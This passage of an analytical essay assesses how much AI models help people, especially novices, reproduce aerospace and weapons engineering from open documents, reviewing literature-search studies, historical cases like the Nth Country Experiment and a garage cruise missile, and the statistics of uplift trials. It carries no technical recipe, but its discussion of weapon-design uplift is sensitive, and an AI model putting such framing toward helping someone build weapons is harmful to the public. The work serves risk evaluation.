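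In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested how well five AI tools could review the literature on a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. Schultz had previously led a review of the topic and had assembled 102 articles that used the phrase, so the team knew what a complete search should find. The best tool, OpenAI's Codex, found 42 of them, and all five together found 57.

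Much of the shortfall came from limited access. When the researchers logged in through their university library, Codex found 82 articles instead of 42, and Anthropic's Claude Code found 79 instead of 15. Some websites had blocked the tools, and some older articles were online only as scanned images, which the tools could not search for the phrase. Someone looking for old aerospace reports would have the same problems, probably more often, because so many declassified files are scans or have never been digitized. The comparison favors the humans, though, because the researchers' own list defined what counted as complete.

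Other systems have done somewhat better on narrower searches. *AutoSynthesis* (2026), an automated system for pooling the results of separate studies, included five of the seven studies that human researchers had used for the same question.

AI models are notorious for inventing sources at this step. A Nature abstract reproduced in infoDOCKET's *Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval augmented language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, invented 78 to 90 percent of its citations. Tools that search before they answer have greatly reduced the problem. Al Kalbani and colleagues found no invented articles in their five main searches, but they did find one in a sixth search, which they excluded for other reasons. Even a novice can catch an invented source by trying to look it up.

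A source that the model missed is much harder to notice. Of the 102 articles, 45 were not named by any of the five tools, and a user without the full list would have had no reason to suspect that they existed. In aerospace, a specialist who remembers the programme is the most likely to notice such a gap.

Summaries can also contain smaller errors. In the weather study, one tool replaced "mechanism" with "mechanics", which made a sentence meaningless, and two tools changed or invented technical terms. A specialist would spot these errors at once, but a novice might adopt a wrong term and then search for it.

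### Comparing sources that disagree

Once it has the documents, a model can put their figures in a table, convert the units and point out where two reports differ. This work is tedious, and people often do it badly when they are tired, but the difficult part is deciding which figure to believe.

Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools all 102 articles and asked them to record how each article used the term. Codex and Claude copied every quotation correctly, while Google's NotebookLM altered seven of its 101. All three correctly identified the 18 articles that discussed the weather pattern in depth, but they also put 40 to 79 percent of the passing mentions in that group. A similar mistake with engineering reports would be to give an author's offhand estimate the same weight as a measurement.

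The tools then wrote syntheses of the articles, and two experts graded them without knowing which tool had written which. The experts thought the syntheses were mostly accurate, but one found little insight in any of the three. One tool claimed "absolute consensus" where the literature did not support it, despite instructions not to. Another described the plume as a warm, moist layer, repeating an error found in several of the articles. The original definition has warm, dry air above a moist layer. Old engineering reports that copy a wrong figure from each other could mislead a model in the same way.

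*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test. The researchers took the questions from 268 recent reviews by Cochrane, an organisation whose experts combine the results of medical studies, and asked AI systems to answer them from the open web. The researchers scored each answer on how much of it was correct and how much of the experts' conclusion it covered, with 1 as a perfect score.

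The best system scored 0.508 when it could find the finished Cochrane review online and 0.337 when the reviews were blocked. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 0.411. Depending on the system, between 45 and 84 percent of conclusions contained at least one statement that contradicted the review.

The blocked condition seems more relevant to aerospace documents that nobody has put together before. A model only has to find and explain a good textbook where one exists, but for an abandoned programme known from scattered reports, it has to put the reports together itself, as a textbook author would have done.

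Most of the errors came after the search. Jung and colleagues examined 20 records of the systems at work and found synthesis failures in 18. Some systems presented very uncertain evidence as firm, and some gave effect sizes that did not appear in any source they had retrieved. Such a figure is more dangerous to an engineer than an absurd one because it falls in the expected range. A careful novice can ask for the page number and check that the figure is there. But if the figure applies to a different version of the machine, only someone who understands the reports is likely to notice.

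The scores may be somewhat harsh. A true statement counted against a system if the Cochrane review did not support it, and the two doctors who helped check the grading agreed with each other on only 69 percent of those judgements. No human experts answered the same questions under the same conditions. But the experts' published conclusions scored 0.95 on the same scale, so a high score was possible.

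### Why another test was more favourable

OpenScholar, an AI model built to answer questions from scientific papers, did much better. According to the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026), it cited sources as accurately as human experts, and 16 scientists preferred its answers to expert-written ones 51 percent of the time. They preferred the answers of a version that used GPT-4o 70 percent of the time, but those of GPT-4o on its own only 32 percent of the time. Giving the same model a good library of papers and a way to check its own draft therefore made a large difference.

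The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the scientists chose the answer they preferred, which is a looser standard than agreement with a systematic review. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'* (2026) adds that the human writers were PhD students and postdoctoral researchers and that the AI answers were about two to three times as long. A longer answer may be better because it covers more, but it also contains more claims to check. OpenScholar's developers caution that such systems cannot fully automate the work, according to Nature Asia's *Improving AI-guided reviews of scientific literature* (2026).

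None of these tests used aerospace documents. They suggest that a model can give a trained reader a useful draft summary of the evidence, but they don't show that an untrained reader could safely build from it.

### Filling gaps with calculation and code

When the documents leave something out, a model can suggest a method, carry out the calculation and write the code for a simulation. This may help a trained engineer most, since writing analysis software can take weeks and engineers often have to do it outside their speciality.

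*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent that combines reading with data analysis. Given a data set and a goal, the agent works for up to 12 hours, reading 1,500 papers and executing 42,000 lines of code in an average run. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three of its reports and judged 79.4 percent accurate. They could reproduce 85.5 percent of the statements from data analysis and confirm 82.1 percent of those from the literature, but judged only 57.9 percent of those that combined the two to be accurate. These figures are rough, because the company that makes the agent led the study and three reports are a small sample. It still makes sense that the combined statements were the least accurate, since an interpretation can be wrong even when the analysis and reading behind it are both right.

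Small error rates also compound. If a design rests on ten claims from the literature, each with an independent 82.1 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is only about 14 percent. An engineer who checks the claims can do much better, but checking takes some of the time the model saved.

Calculations often fail because of a missed assumption. In one run, Kosmos studied chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and ruled out one explanation for how their levels had changed. Its developers acknowledged that this conclusion wasn't definitive, because the data showed the levels at a single moment, not how fast the brain was making each chemical. The analysis was otherwise very close to the one human scientists had done.

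An aerospace equivalent would be using a low-speed airflow formula near the speed of sound, where air behaves differently. The code would run without an error and print a believable number. An aerodynamics engineer would probably ask about the speed before looking at the result, but a novice might take the successful run as evidence that the result was right.

### A tutor at the workbench

Once building begins, models help in a different way, because they can explain an idea again in simpler words or work through it with the reader's own numbers, which a textbook can't do. They can also answer basic questions that people are too embarrassed to ask a colleague. For someone working alone, this replaces some of the help that friendly colleagues in a nearby laboratory would provide.

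It could also supply some of the knowledge authors leave out. Collins's laser builders needed to know that one wire had to be short, which the circuit diagram didn't show. Electrical engineers already knew that long wires can cause trouble in fast, high-voltage circuits, so a model trained on their writing might well have suggested a short wire. But the builder would have had to tell the model where the capacitor stood, and had no reason to think it mattered. A photograph might solve that problem, since it can show things the builder didn't think to describe.

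This help works best when the missing knowledge is written down somewhere else, and much less well when nobody has recorded it, such as how a particular weld should look as it forms. King, who has spent decades automating science and is generally optimistic about it, lists physical grounding and tacit experimental understanding among the areas where human scientists remain superior. That is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, and better cameras and sensors may reduce the human advantage.

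A model can give wrong assembly advice that looks ordinary. For example, a novice builder who has oiled a bolt's thread might ask how hard to tighten it, and the model might give the figure for a dry bolt. Oil reduces friction, so the same turning force stretches the bolt further and may damage it. An experienced mechanic would ask whether the thread was oiled. The novice may not learn of the mistake until the bolt fails, perhaps long after the conversation.

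### Working out why a test failed

After a failed test, a model can search the recorded data for the moment something changed, compare the run with earlier ones and list possible causes. The model's typical error is to diagnose the failure confidently from incomplete evidence.

If a temperature reading suddenly jumps, the part may have overheated or the sensor may have a loose connector. A model given only the data file may attribute the jump to overheating and recommend a redesign, while a technician at the machine would first check the connector.

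The next test can expose a wrong diagnosis, whatever the builder's training, but each test takes time. Suppose a machine has 20 faults, the builder can attempt one repair per test, and half of the attempts address the right cause. The builder will need about 40 tests on average. If a model raises the success rate to 80 percent, the average falls to about 25. That saves 15 weekends for a small drone that flies every weekend, and almost four years for a machine that takes three months to prepare for each test. So good diagnosis could help most on projects where hands-on testing is the main obstacle.

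This calculation assumes that the model diagnoses large, unusual machines as well as small, common ones, which seems unlikely. Drone hobbyists have posted thousands of descriptions of crashes and repairs for a model to learn from, but the companies that make large jet engines mostly keep such records private.

### Four different gains

People who say that AI "helps" with engineering may mean that it saves time, replaces labour, supplies expertise or produces new results. A test of one of these provides little evidence about the others.

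The easiest benefit to establish is time saved, where the same person does the same job to the same standard, but sooner. *SciDaSynth* reports a user study in which a tool that helps people extract data from papers made the work more efficient, with accuracy comparable to the human baseline. Accuracy was below 90 percent in both cases, even though the questions were simple. The tool used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so current models may do better.

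Labour replaced means that a project needs fewer people. Mitchener and colleagues estimate that one Kosmos run does about 4.1 months of expert work. They assumed that an expert needs 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each data analysis. An average run has about 1,500 papers and 166 analyses, which comes to 707 hours, and they count 174 hours as a month. But few experts would read 1,500 papers to answer one question. They would choose the most promising 50, so much of the work in the estimate is work nobody would have done. Seven groups of collaborating scientists gave a higher estimate of about six months for their own findings. Their figure has the advantage of starting from the results, but it relies on their guess about work they didn't do.

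Expertise supplied means that someone can do a task that was previously beyond them. People worried about novices are most concerned about this gain, but the literature tests provide the least evidence about it because experts grade the model's answers. A novice given the same answer may misread it or fail to see which parts are wrong.

New results are discoveries that nobody had made before, like Swanson's hypothesis. Mitchener and colleagues highlight seven findings by Kosmos. They say three reproduced work by human scientists and four were new contributions. Experts in each field checked the findings, but the developers chose which seven to present. An AI model working from declassified aerospace documents might recover something that a government programme had learned decades ago and never published. That would be new only to the public, but it would matter nearly as much for uplift as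 a new discovery.

### "Only faster"?

Fast Company's *How large language models can reconstruct forbidden knowledge* makes a much stronger claim. It cites John Phillips, a Princeton student who designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources in the 1970s, and says language models can now do the same thing, "only faster, broader, at scale".

This is fairly convincing as a claim about gathering information. Freeman Dyson, the physicist who supervised Phillips, was most alarmed by how quickly a student had collected the material. An AI model with access to a good library can search far faster than any student. The gaps that Al Kalbani and colleagues found would shrink further if more archives put searchable text online.

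Phillips then produced a design that looked plausible on paper, but nobody built or tested it, so it is not evidence that a person or a model working from public sources will arrive at a design that works. A model can write plausible designs faster, including wrong ones, and people without the relevant training may not be able to tell which are wrong.

When a model writes designs quickly, checking them can become the bottleneck. Suppose a model produces 100 designs in a day, five of them are sound, and an expert needs a week to check each one. On average, the expert will take about 17 weeks to find the first sound design, so shortening the model's day of work would save little time. The user would gain much more from a model that could reliably discard most of the bad designs.

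Some fields can automate this checking. In mathematics, a computer can verify a formal proof line by line, so earlier wrong proofs don't matter. Engineers can use simulations to eliminate many bad designs cheaply, but simulations depend on the assumptions of whoever set them up, including any that the AI model missed. The rest of the checking requires a test stand, and searching the literature faster does little to shorten a three-month wait for the next test.

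## What people have built from open sources without AI

An AI model can add little to a task that people already manage without one, so claims about how much AI helps depend partly on what people have done without it. The best-documented attempt to design a weapon from open sources concerned a nuclear weapon and produced only a paper design. No aerospace project has as good a public record, but some amateurs in that field have built hardware.

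### The Nth Country Experiment

When France tested a nuclear bomb in 1960, it became the fourth country to have one. American analysts began to worry about the "Nth country", an unspecified state that would get the bomb later. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed American nuclear weapons, set out to learn how hard the design work would be for such a state. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) explains that the aim was to see whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified material.

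The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates. They worked on the project part-time from May 1964. Robert Selden, another new PhD, joined full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The three had done research on radioactive decay, solid materials and liquid helium.

The three could use any unclassified document they could find. They could also ask the laboratory for calculations or experiments, but they had to do so in writing and state exactly what they wanted. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) says the organisers feared that a raised eyebrow might give something away. The staff also volunteered nothing, and the report compares them to a New Englander who confirms that a road goes to Boston without telling the driver he is heading the wrong way.

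The physicists could not be completely isolated inside a weapons laboratory. Anything they designed was legally secret as soon as they wrote it down, so they held security clearances, but they avoided all secret documents. They also kept a list of possible leaks. Selden once left when he heard a colleague next door start drawing on a blackboard and say "detonation". Dobson noticed that even a casual remark could be informative if the listener knew that the speaker understood weapons. The incidents in the released text look minor, but government reviewers removed others.

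The laboratory had planned for one year, but the experiment took almost three. The total effort was about three person-years, nearly half of it spent on the final report and other documentation. The physicists kept underestimating how much longer they needed. They had no complete design until December 1965, so under the original deadline the laboratory might well have recorded a failure. They thought they could have finished a simpler type of weapon much sooner, but they chose the harder one partly because it was more interesting. The rules also let them decide when to stop, so the experiment was a better measure of how long the job took than of whether a team would succeed in a fixed time.

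Some of the delay came from the rules. Written questions took a long time to word, and so did interpreting the answers. Early on, the physicists postponed or never made some requests because they didn't want to look foolish to the senior staff who would read them. They also had no wider group of colleagues to argue with. A real national programme would have had fewer of these problems, so it might have needed less effort to produce the same design.

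But it would have needed good people. When someone asked whether any three physicists could have done it, James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the summary report, suggested not (National Security Archive, 2025). The laboratory hired selectively, and these three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. They had no experience of weapons, but they were much more highly trained than the novices that most AI commitments are about.

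### How good was the design?

The experiment ended in April 1967 with a "hypothetical test", for which nobody built anything. Laboratory physicists examined the design with computer programs that the three designers had not had, and some of their numbers disagreed with the designers'. Two of the physicists wrote in the published critique that confidence in the expected yield (the size of the explosion) was "unwarranted".

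The overall verdict was still favourable, and a State Department notice from the time called the design workable. According to the National Security Archive, Dobson recalled decades later that Frank had told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. Reviewers have withheld the report's main conclusions and its bibliography, so the public does not know the judges' full reasons for considering the design credible, or which documents had helped most. The judges were qualified, but they worked for the laboratory that ran the experiment.

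The experiment left out much of what a real programme would have to do. Under its rules, the physicists assumed that any material could be made into any shape, so they did not have to deal with purchasing or manufacture. The rules also excluded production of the nuclear material, which Frank described as one of the two major technical problems for a new nuclear state. According to an estimate in an appendix, a small weapons plant would need about 400 staff. The programme would also need a reactor and processing plants, which would cost some $60 million and employ several hundred more people. In one year, the 400 weapons plant staff would do over 130 times as much work as went into the entire design.

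The physicists had completed the first three of the five steps, from finding documents to filling gaps by analysis. They had not done the last two, building and testing, which depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

### A student paper with an A

John Phillips's Princeton paper looks like a one-man version of the same experiment, but his judge applied a much lower standard. Phillips submitted it in May 1976 as a junior-year physics project. His supervisor, Freeman Dyson, promised to tell him nothing classified. Phillips used declassified books and reports, worked out some of the physics himself, and telephoned companies under false pretences.

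Dyson gave the paper an A and took it out of circulation. He was a distinguished physicist, so the grade is some evidence of the paper's quality, but he was grading an undergraduate's independent work. No weapons laboratory published a check of the design comparable to Livermore's. Dyson later wrote that the sketch of the bomb was "far too sketchy" for the question of whether it would explode to be meaningful. Some newspapers nevertheless implied that Phillips had built a bomb.

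### Fifteen years to reach space

Students founded the University of Southern California's Rocket Propulsion Laboratory in 2004 and aimed to send a rocket past the Kármán line, a conventional boundary of space 100 kilometres up. A rocket they built crossed it in April 2019, in what SpaceWar's *USC Students Win the Collegiate Space Race* describes as their fourth attempt.

The previous attempt, in September 2018, may also have succeeded. But the students had failed to activate the rocket's electronics, so they had no flight data to confirm it, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *A Rocket Built By Students Reached Space For the First Time*.

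Even the 2019 result was somewhat uncertain. IFLScience's *A Rocket Built by Students Has Blasted Into Space* gives the peak altitude as 103,571 metres, plus or minus 5,120 metres, so the rocket could have fallen up to about 1,500 metres short of the 100-kilometre line. The group published an analysis that put the chance it had crossed the line at 90 percent, according to Space Daily's *USC Students Win the Collegiate Space Race* (2019). *USC Rocket Propulsion Laboratory Receives Special Honor* (Shah, 2019) reports that the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a professional society, later honoured the students for the achievement. A later rocket from the group went well past the line, reaching 470,400 feet, or about 143 kilometres, according to the Daily Trojan's *USC Rocket Propulsion Laboratory reaches the stars*.

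The students' lead engineer put the effort at nearly 15 years and "probably over a million hours of work". That guess is fairly plausible. Tech Explorist reports that more than 90 students took part in the 2019 effort, and if the group had always had 90 members, a million hours would come to about 14 hours a week each. At 2,000 hours a year, a million hours is 500 person-years, more than 160 times the effort of the Nth Country Experiment. Many of those hours presumably went to training new members, since experienced students graduate.

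The students were free to consult professors and fellow students at their engineering school as well as published documents. Their success therefore shows what trainees can do with a good deal of support, not what a reader could do alone.

The published accounts don't include a breakdown of the million hours into reading, calculating, building and repairing. If, for example, a quarter went on reading and calculating, and an AI model had halved that time, the students would have saved 125,000 hours and still had 875,000 to do. They might have saved more if the model had caught mistakes before a launch.

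### The cruise missile in the garage

In June 2003 Bruce Simpson, an internet developer in New Zealand, was building what he called a cruise missile at home. AFP's *New Zealand man building cruise missile in garage, posting details on Net* (2003) reports that he claimed he could build it for under $5,000 with legal, off-the-shelf equipment. Simpson said he decided to build it after American military experts challenged his claim that it would be easy.

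By then he had test-fired several jet engines, but the rest of the project was still a plan. MacLeod, in the New Zealand Herald, described what the missiles could do "if they function properly" and said Simpson would ask the air force to help him test them. In December he abandoned the project. *DIY Cruise Missile Shot Down* (2003) reports his explanation that the New Zealand government had pursued him for back taxes after an American official called his efforts unhelpful. The tax department did bankrupt him, but the claim of a political motive is his own. There seems to be no report of a flight before he gave up, yet AFP's *Iran Woos New Zealand DIY Cruise Missile Builder* (2003) was already referring to "his homebuilt cruise missile", as if he had finished it.

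Simpson also said that anyone with half a brain could build one, but he had engine experience that most people don't have. In 2001 a state technology agency awarded him a $31,000 grant to develop a jet engine, though he never used the money, and an official there thought he was "a pretty clever guy". His $5,000 budget presumably didn't include the time he had spent gaining that experience.

In an analysis of the project, NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and other security threats, questions the "supposed ease" of building a simple cruise missile from commercial parts. Governments also found missiles difficult to build. Gormley (2002) told the US Senate that developing cruise missiles domestically was the slowest way for a state to acquire a militarily significant capability, and that foreign help strongly affected the pace and quality of the work.

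Still, Simpson stopped for lack of money and, by his account, because of official pressure, so his case doesn't show that he would have failed at the engineering. Better commercial parts are also available now than in 2003. The project is weak evidence either way, and people who cite it as proof that an amateur built a cruise missile are relying on Simpson's claim.

### Junior officers with a library card

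The US Air Force came closer to running an experiment. *Group chops away at space system's weaknesses* (Kleiman, 2006) describes its Space Countermeasures Hands On Program, or Space CHOP. In a typical mission, four junior officers, most with engineering or physical science degrees, spent about four months looking for weaknesses in a military space system they knew nothing about. They used the internet and libraries, but like Phillips they didn't rely on documents alone. They also used social engineering, which means talking people into giving information by telephone or computer.

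According to *Unique mission focuses on exposing systems' vulnerabilities* (Kleiman, 2006), the programme ran three or four missions a year, each with a new team so that nobody brought preconceptions from earlier missions. Each customer received a classified report and several binders of what the team had found in open sources.

These accounts describe the set-up fairly well but give little detail about results. Kleiman worked in the Air Force laboratory's public affairs office. He writes that teams achieved their objectives "more often than not", but doesn't say how hard the objectives were or who decided whether a team had met them. Finding a weakness is also a different task from building something to exploit it.

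The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Space Countermeasures Hands-On Program Designs Docking Nanosatellite in Six Weeks* describes how four people with no satellite design experience designed a small satellite to dock gently with another one in orbit. They planned to use government surplus and hobby-shop materials. The laboratory thought the complete system could cost less than $100,000 and said the team's briefing highly impressed the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board.

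That is a striking result for six weeks, but the laboratory describes a concept and reports no flight. The California students could probably also have produced an impressive briefing on their rocket after six weeks.

Teams in an earlier version of the programme, which ran from the early 1990s to 2003, looked for flaws in American missile defences. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* questions the old assumption that states can easily develop ways to defeat such defences, because American-built systems in Ukraine have intercepted Russian missiles equipped with countermeasures. This evidence concerns Russia's weapons rather than the work of a team of four lieutenants, and the teams' findings are mostly secret, so it doesn't refute those findings. But it is a reason not to count a weakness identified on paper as a working countermeasure.

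### What the cases have in common

| Case | Team | Time | Money | Expert help | Output | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nth Country Experiment | Three new physics PhDs, at most two or three at once | Almost three years; three person-years | Not reported | Written answers from laboratory staff | Paper design | The laboratory that ran it |
| Phillips | One undergraduate | Within one academic year | Not reported | A supervisor, plus calls to companies | Student paper | His supervisor |
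| California students | Over 90 in 2019 | About 15 years; perhaps 500 person-years | Not reported | An engineering school | Rocket that probably reached space | Flight data, which the students analysed |
| Simpson | One man with engine experience | Abandoned in December 2003 | $5,000 planned | Not reported | Test-fired engines | No independent test reported |
| Space CHOP satellite | Four people new to satellite design | Six weeks | Under $100,000 estimated | Not reported | Design concept | Air Force advisory board |

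A few educated people took between six weeks and three years to produce paper designs that impressed experts, while the students took about 15 years to get a rocket into space. The projects differed in too many ways for the gap between three and 500 person-years to measure the extra work of building hardware. Even so, the comparison suggests that trained people can already produce respectable paper designs without AI, which leaves AI less room to add designs they could not otherwise produce. It could still save them a good deal of time.

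Collecting technical material without AI has also become easier. Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden used a laboratory library, and Phillips used a telephone. Someone working without AI today has web search, free engineering software and far more digitised reports, and would probably collect the same amount of material sooner. Comparing a current model with a physicist of 1964 would therefore credit the model with improvements that came from the internet.

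### The attempts nobody remembers

These cases all attracted attention, so they are a poor guide to how often people succeed. The students' rivals provide rare evidence about less successful attempts. SpaceWar and USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school, together name nine other universities whose teams were trying to reach space, including Princeton, MIT and Delft. By 2019, after more than a decade of competition, one of the ten teams had a credible claim to have reached space. The overall success rate may be lower, because this count leaves out any group that gave up early or never became well known enough to be considered a rival. Teams that hadn't reached space by 2019 might still do so later, though.

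The other cases have no such list. If 20 other students tried to write Phillips's paper and gave up in the second week, no newspaper would have reported it. Simpson's unfinished project is famous because he announced it in advance, and a more cautious builder who stopped at the same stage would have left no public record.

The public record also omits some successes, because governments keep weapons work secret and people building something illegal have good reason not to publish. Nobody knows whether these hidden successes outnumber the failures that were too dull to report, so the historical cases can't be used to calculate a success rate.

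Livermore avoided part of this problem by choosing its participants and writing its rules before anyone knew the result. But it ran the experiment only once, and it might have been less willing to present a failure around the country. Someone at a briefing asked what the laboratory would have done if the physicists had not succeeded, but reviewers removed the answer.

Space CHOP may have the best data on what junior engineers can do without AI. At three or four missions a year, each with a new team, five years would have produced 15 to 20 attempts, and "more often than not" implies that some failed. A list of each team's objective and result would be better evidence than all the famous cases together, but the final reports are classified.

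## How to measure uplift against novices and experts

The historical cases can't show how often people succeed without AI, so researchers have to measure that baseline themselves. The usual method is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to do the same task with or without the AI model, then compare the results. Without random assignment, the most motivated people might choose to use AI, and researchers would mistake the effect of their effort for the effect of the model.

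Even then, the answer depends a good deal on who takes part, what the other group may use and which figure the researchers report.

### Three comparisons

Researchers can measure uplift for novices directly by comparing novices who have AI with novices who have only ordinary search tools. Comparing novices who have AI with experts shows how close the novices come to a professional standard, but not how much the model helped them. Researchers can also compare experts with and without AI, which may matter most in aerospace.

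As an invented example, suppose 10 percent of novices complete an engineering task with ordinary search (N), 25 percent of novices complete it with AI (N_AI), and 60 percent of experts complete it without AI (E). The novices' gain from AI can look modest or dramatic, depending on the formula used to measure it.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | N_AI − N | 15 percentage points |
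| Ratio | N_AI / N | 2.5 times |
| Share of the expert gap closed | (N_AI − N)/(E − N) | 30% |

A ratio can make a small gain look large. An increase from 1 percent to 2.5 percent is the same ratio as an increase from 10 percent to 25 percent, but among 1,000 novices it means 15 more successes rather than 150. The share of the gap that novices close also depends on how well the experts perform. If a weaker panel of experts had succeeded only 35 percent of the time, novices who improved from 10 percent to 25 percent would have closed 60 percent of the gap.

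The share can also exceed 100 percent. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people on biology questions they answered on a computer. On a virology test, novices scored 0.051 with the internet alone and 0.277 with AI, while experts without AI scored 0.222. By the formula in the table, AI closed about 132 percent of the gap. The corresponding scores on a test about human pathogens were 0.104, 0.413 and 0.310, which gives 150 percent. On a molecular biology test, however, experts scored 0.325 and novices with AI scored 0.253. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study was designed to give novices ample time, so some of the novices' lead on the first two tests may come from the extra time.

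The study's figure that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, so in the usual sense they were about three and a half times as accurate. In the invented example, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 1 to 3, so the odds ratio is 3, while the ratio of the success rates is 2.5.

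The formulas also work for experts, with E_AI and E in place of N_AI and N. But experts often succeed with or without AI, so the time they need is usually more informative than whether they succeed.

### How many people a trial needs

A small trial can easily miss a real effect. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference they care about, which they call the trial's power, and accept a 5 percent risk of announcing a difference in either direction when there is none. For the novices in the example, a standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

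n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [N(1 − N) + N_AI(1 − N_AI)] / (N_AI − N)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the values on the bell curve that correspond to the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent power. With rates of 10 and 25 percent, the formula gives 97 people in each group, and a slightly more exact version gives 100. Smaller effects need far more people. Detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent would take over 430 in each group, even though the success rate doubles.

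*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter test for new claims, with only a 0.5 percent risk of a false alarm, on the grounds that early mistakes in a young field set bad precedents. In the example, that would raise the required size of each group from 100 to about 170. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines makes studies better.

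Recruiting on this scale is hard. Gupta and colleagues invited over 7,000 people to their study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 2,000 registered, and the study ended up with 527 usable teams, divided among four subjects and three experimental groups. If the teams were spread evenly, each subject had about 44 per group, and a comparison of two groups within one subject would have slightly less than an even chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 25 percent.

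*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tested a laboratory protocol on volunteers and concluded that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour rather than seek statistical power. It argues that regulators don't currently need a single yes or no from such studies. Good descriptions are useful because they can show where novices get stuck, but they can't show whether those novices would have got stuck without the model. Developers have also promised to act when a model gives novices meaningful help, which seems hard to do without estimating how much it helps. A randomised trial can provide that estimate while also recording in detail how people behave.

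Another way to recruit fewer people is to give each person many tasks and randomly assign which ones they do with AI. Each person's work with AI can then be compared with their own work without it. This works well for short, separate tasks such as stress calculations, but less well for a long project, because people still remember what they learned from the model when they work without it.

### Multiplying the five steps

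Most trials cover only part of the path from documents to tested hardware, and success on part of the path can be much more likely than success on all of it. If a novice has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at each of the five steps (three with documents at a desk, then building and testing), and the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.5^5, or about 3.1 percent.

If AI raises the chance of success at each of the three document steps to 90 percent but doesn't help with building and testing, the overall chance becomes 0.9³ × 0.5², or about 18 percent. That is nearly six times the baseline, but building and testing now limit further gains. Even if AI made the document steps certain to succeed, the novice's overall chance would be only 25 percent.

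In a trial that covered only the desk work, success would rise from 12.5 to 73 percent, a gain of 60 points. Over the whole project, the same novices gain 15 points. The ratio is 5.8 in both cases, so if the assumptions hold, the ratio from a desk study predicts uplift in finished hardware better than the difference does.

The steps probably aren't independent, though, because people who read documents carefully tend to test carefully too. If half the novices had a 90 percent chance of success at each step and the other half had a 10 percent chance, the average at each step would still be 50 percent. But about 30 percent of the group would finish all five steps without AI, almost ten times as many as the simple calculation predicts, which would leave less for the model to add.

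AI might also change who reaches the building stage. Some novices who would have given up at the reading stage would now start building from a drawing that they don't fully understand and that may contain a wrong figure. If this cut the average chance of success at building and at testing from 50 to 30 percent each, overall success would be under 7 percent rather than 18 percent.

Retries, however, raise the chance of success. Someone with a 50 percent chance per attempt and three independent attempts has an 87.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Where retries are quick and cheap, as with a small drone, building and testing would limit people much less. The calculation is therefore better for finding a bottleneck than for predicting how many people will finish.

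### 153 novices in a laboratory

The best test of whether AI help on written tasks carries over to laboratory work comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together modelled a way of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used isn't known to cause disease.

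The set-up was fairly realistic. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory and could attempt a task as often as they liked. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. Participants also had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

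The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish. Because so few participants finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The lack of a significant difference is therefore only weak evidence that AI made no difference.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They planned this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason for some caution. The upper end of the range may be the most useful result, because it makes a gain of five or ten times look unlikely for these novices and these models.

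The AI group also got further before failing. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, the AI group had a higher success rate than the internet group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. This is roughly what we would expect from the five-step calculation if AI helped people start but the hardest later work still stopped nearly all of them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

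Zhang and colleagues used models from about the same period and found a much larger gain on computer-based questions. The contrast suggests that written test scores may overstate how much models help with lab work, but it doesn't isolate the effect of physical work because the participants and tasks also differed.

The laboratory trial has two other limits when applied to aerospace. It left out buying materials and setting up the laboratory, both of which an independent builder would have to do. Its models are also over a year old, and a trial with current ones could well give a higher figure, especially if participants uploaded more photographs. In this trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded any.

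### What the control group may use

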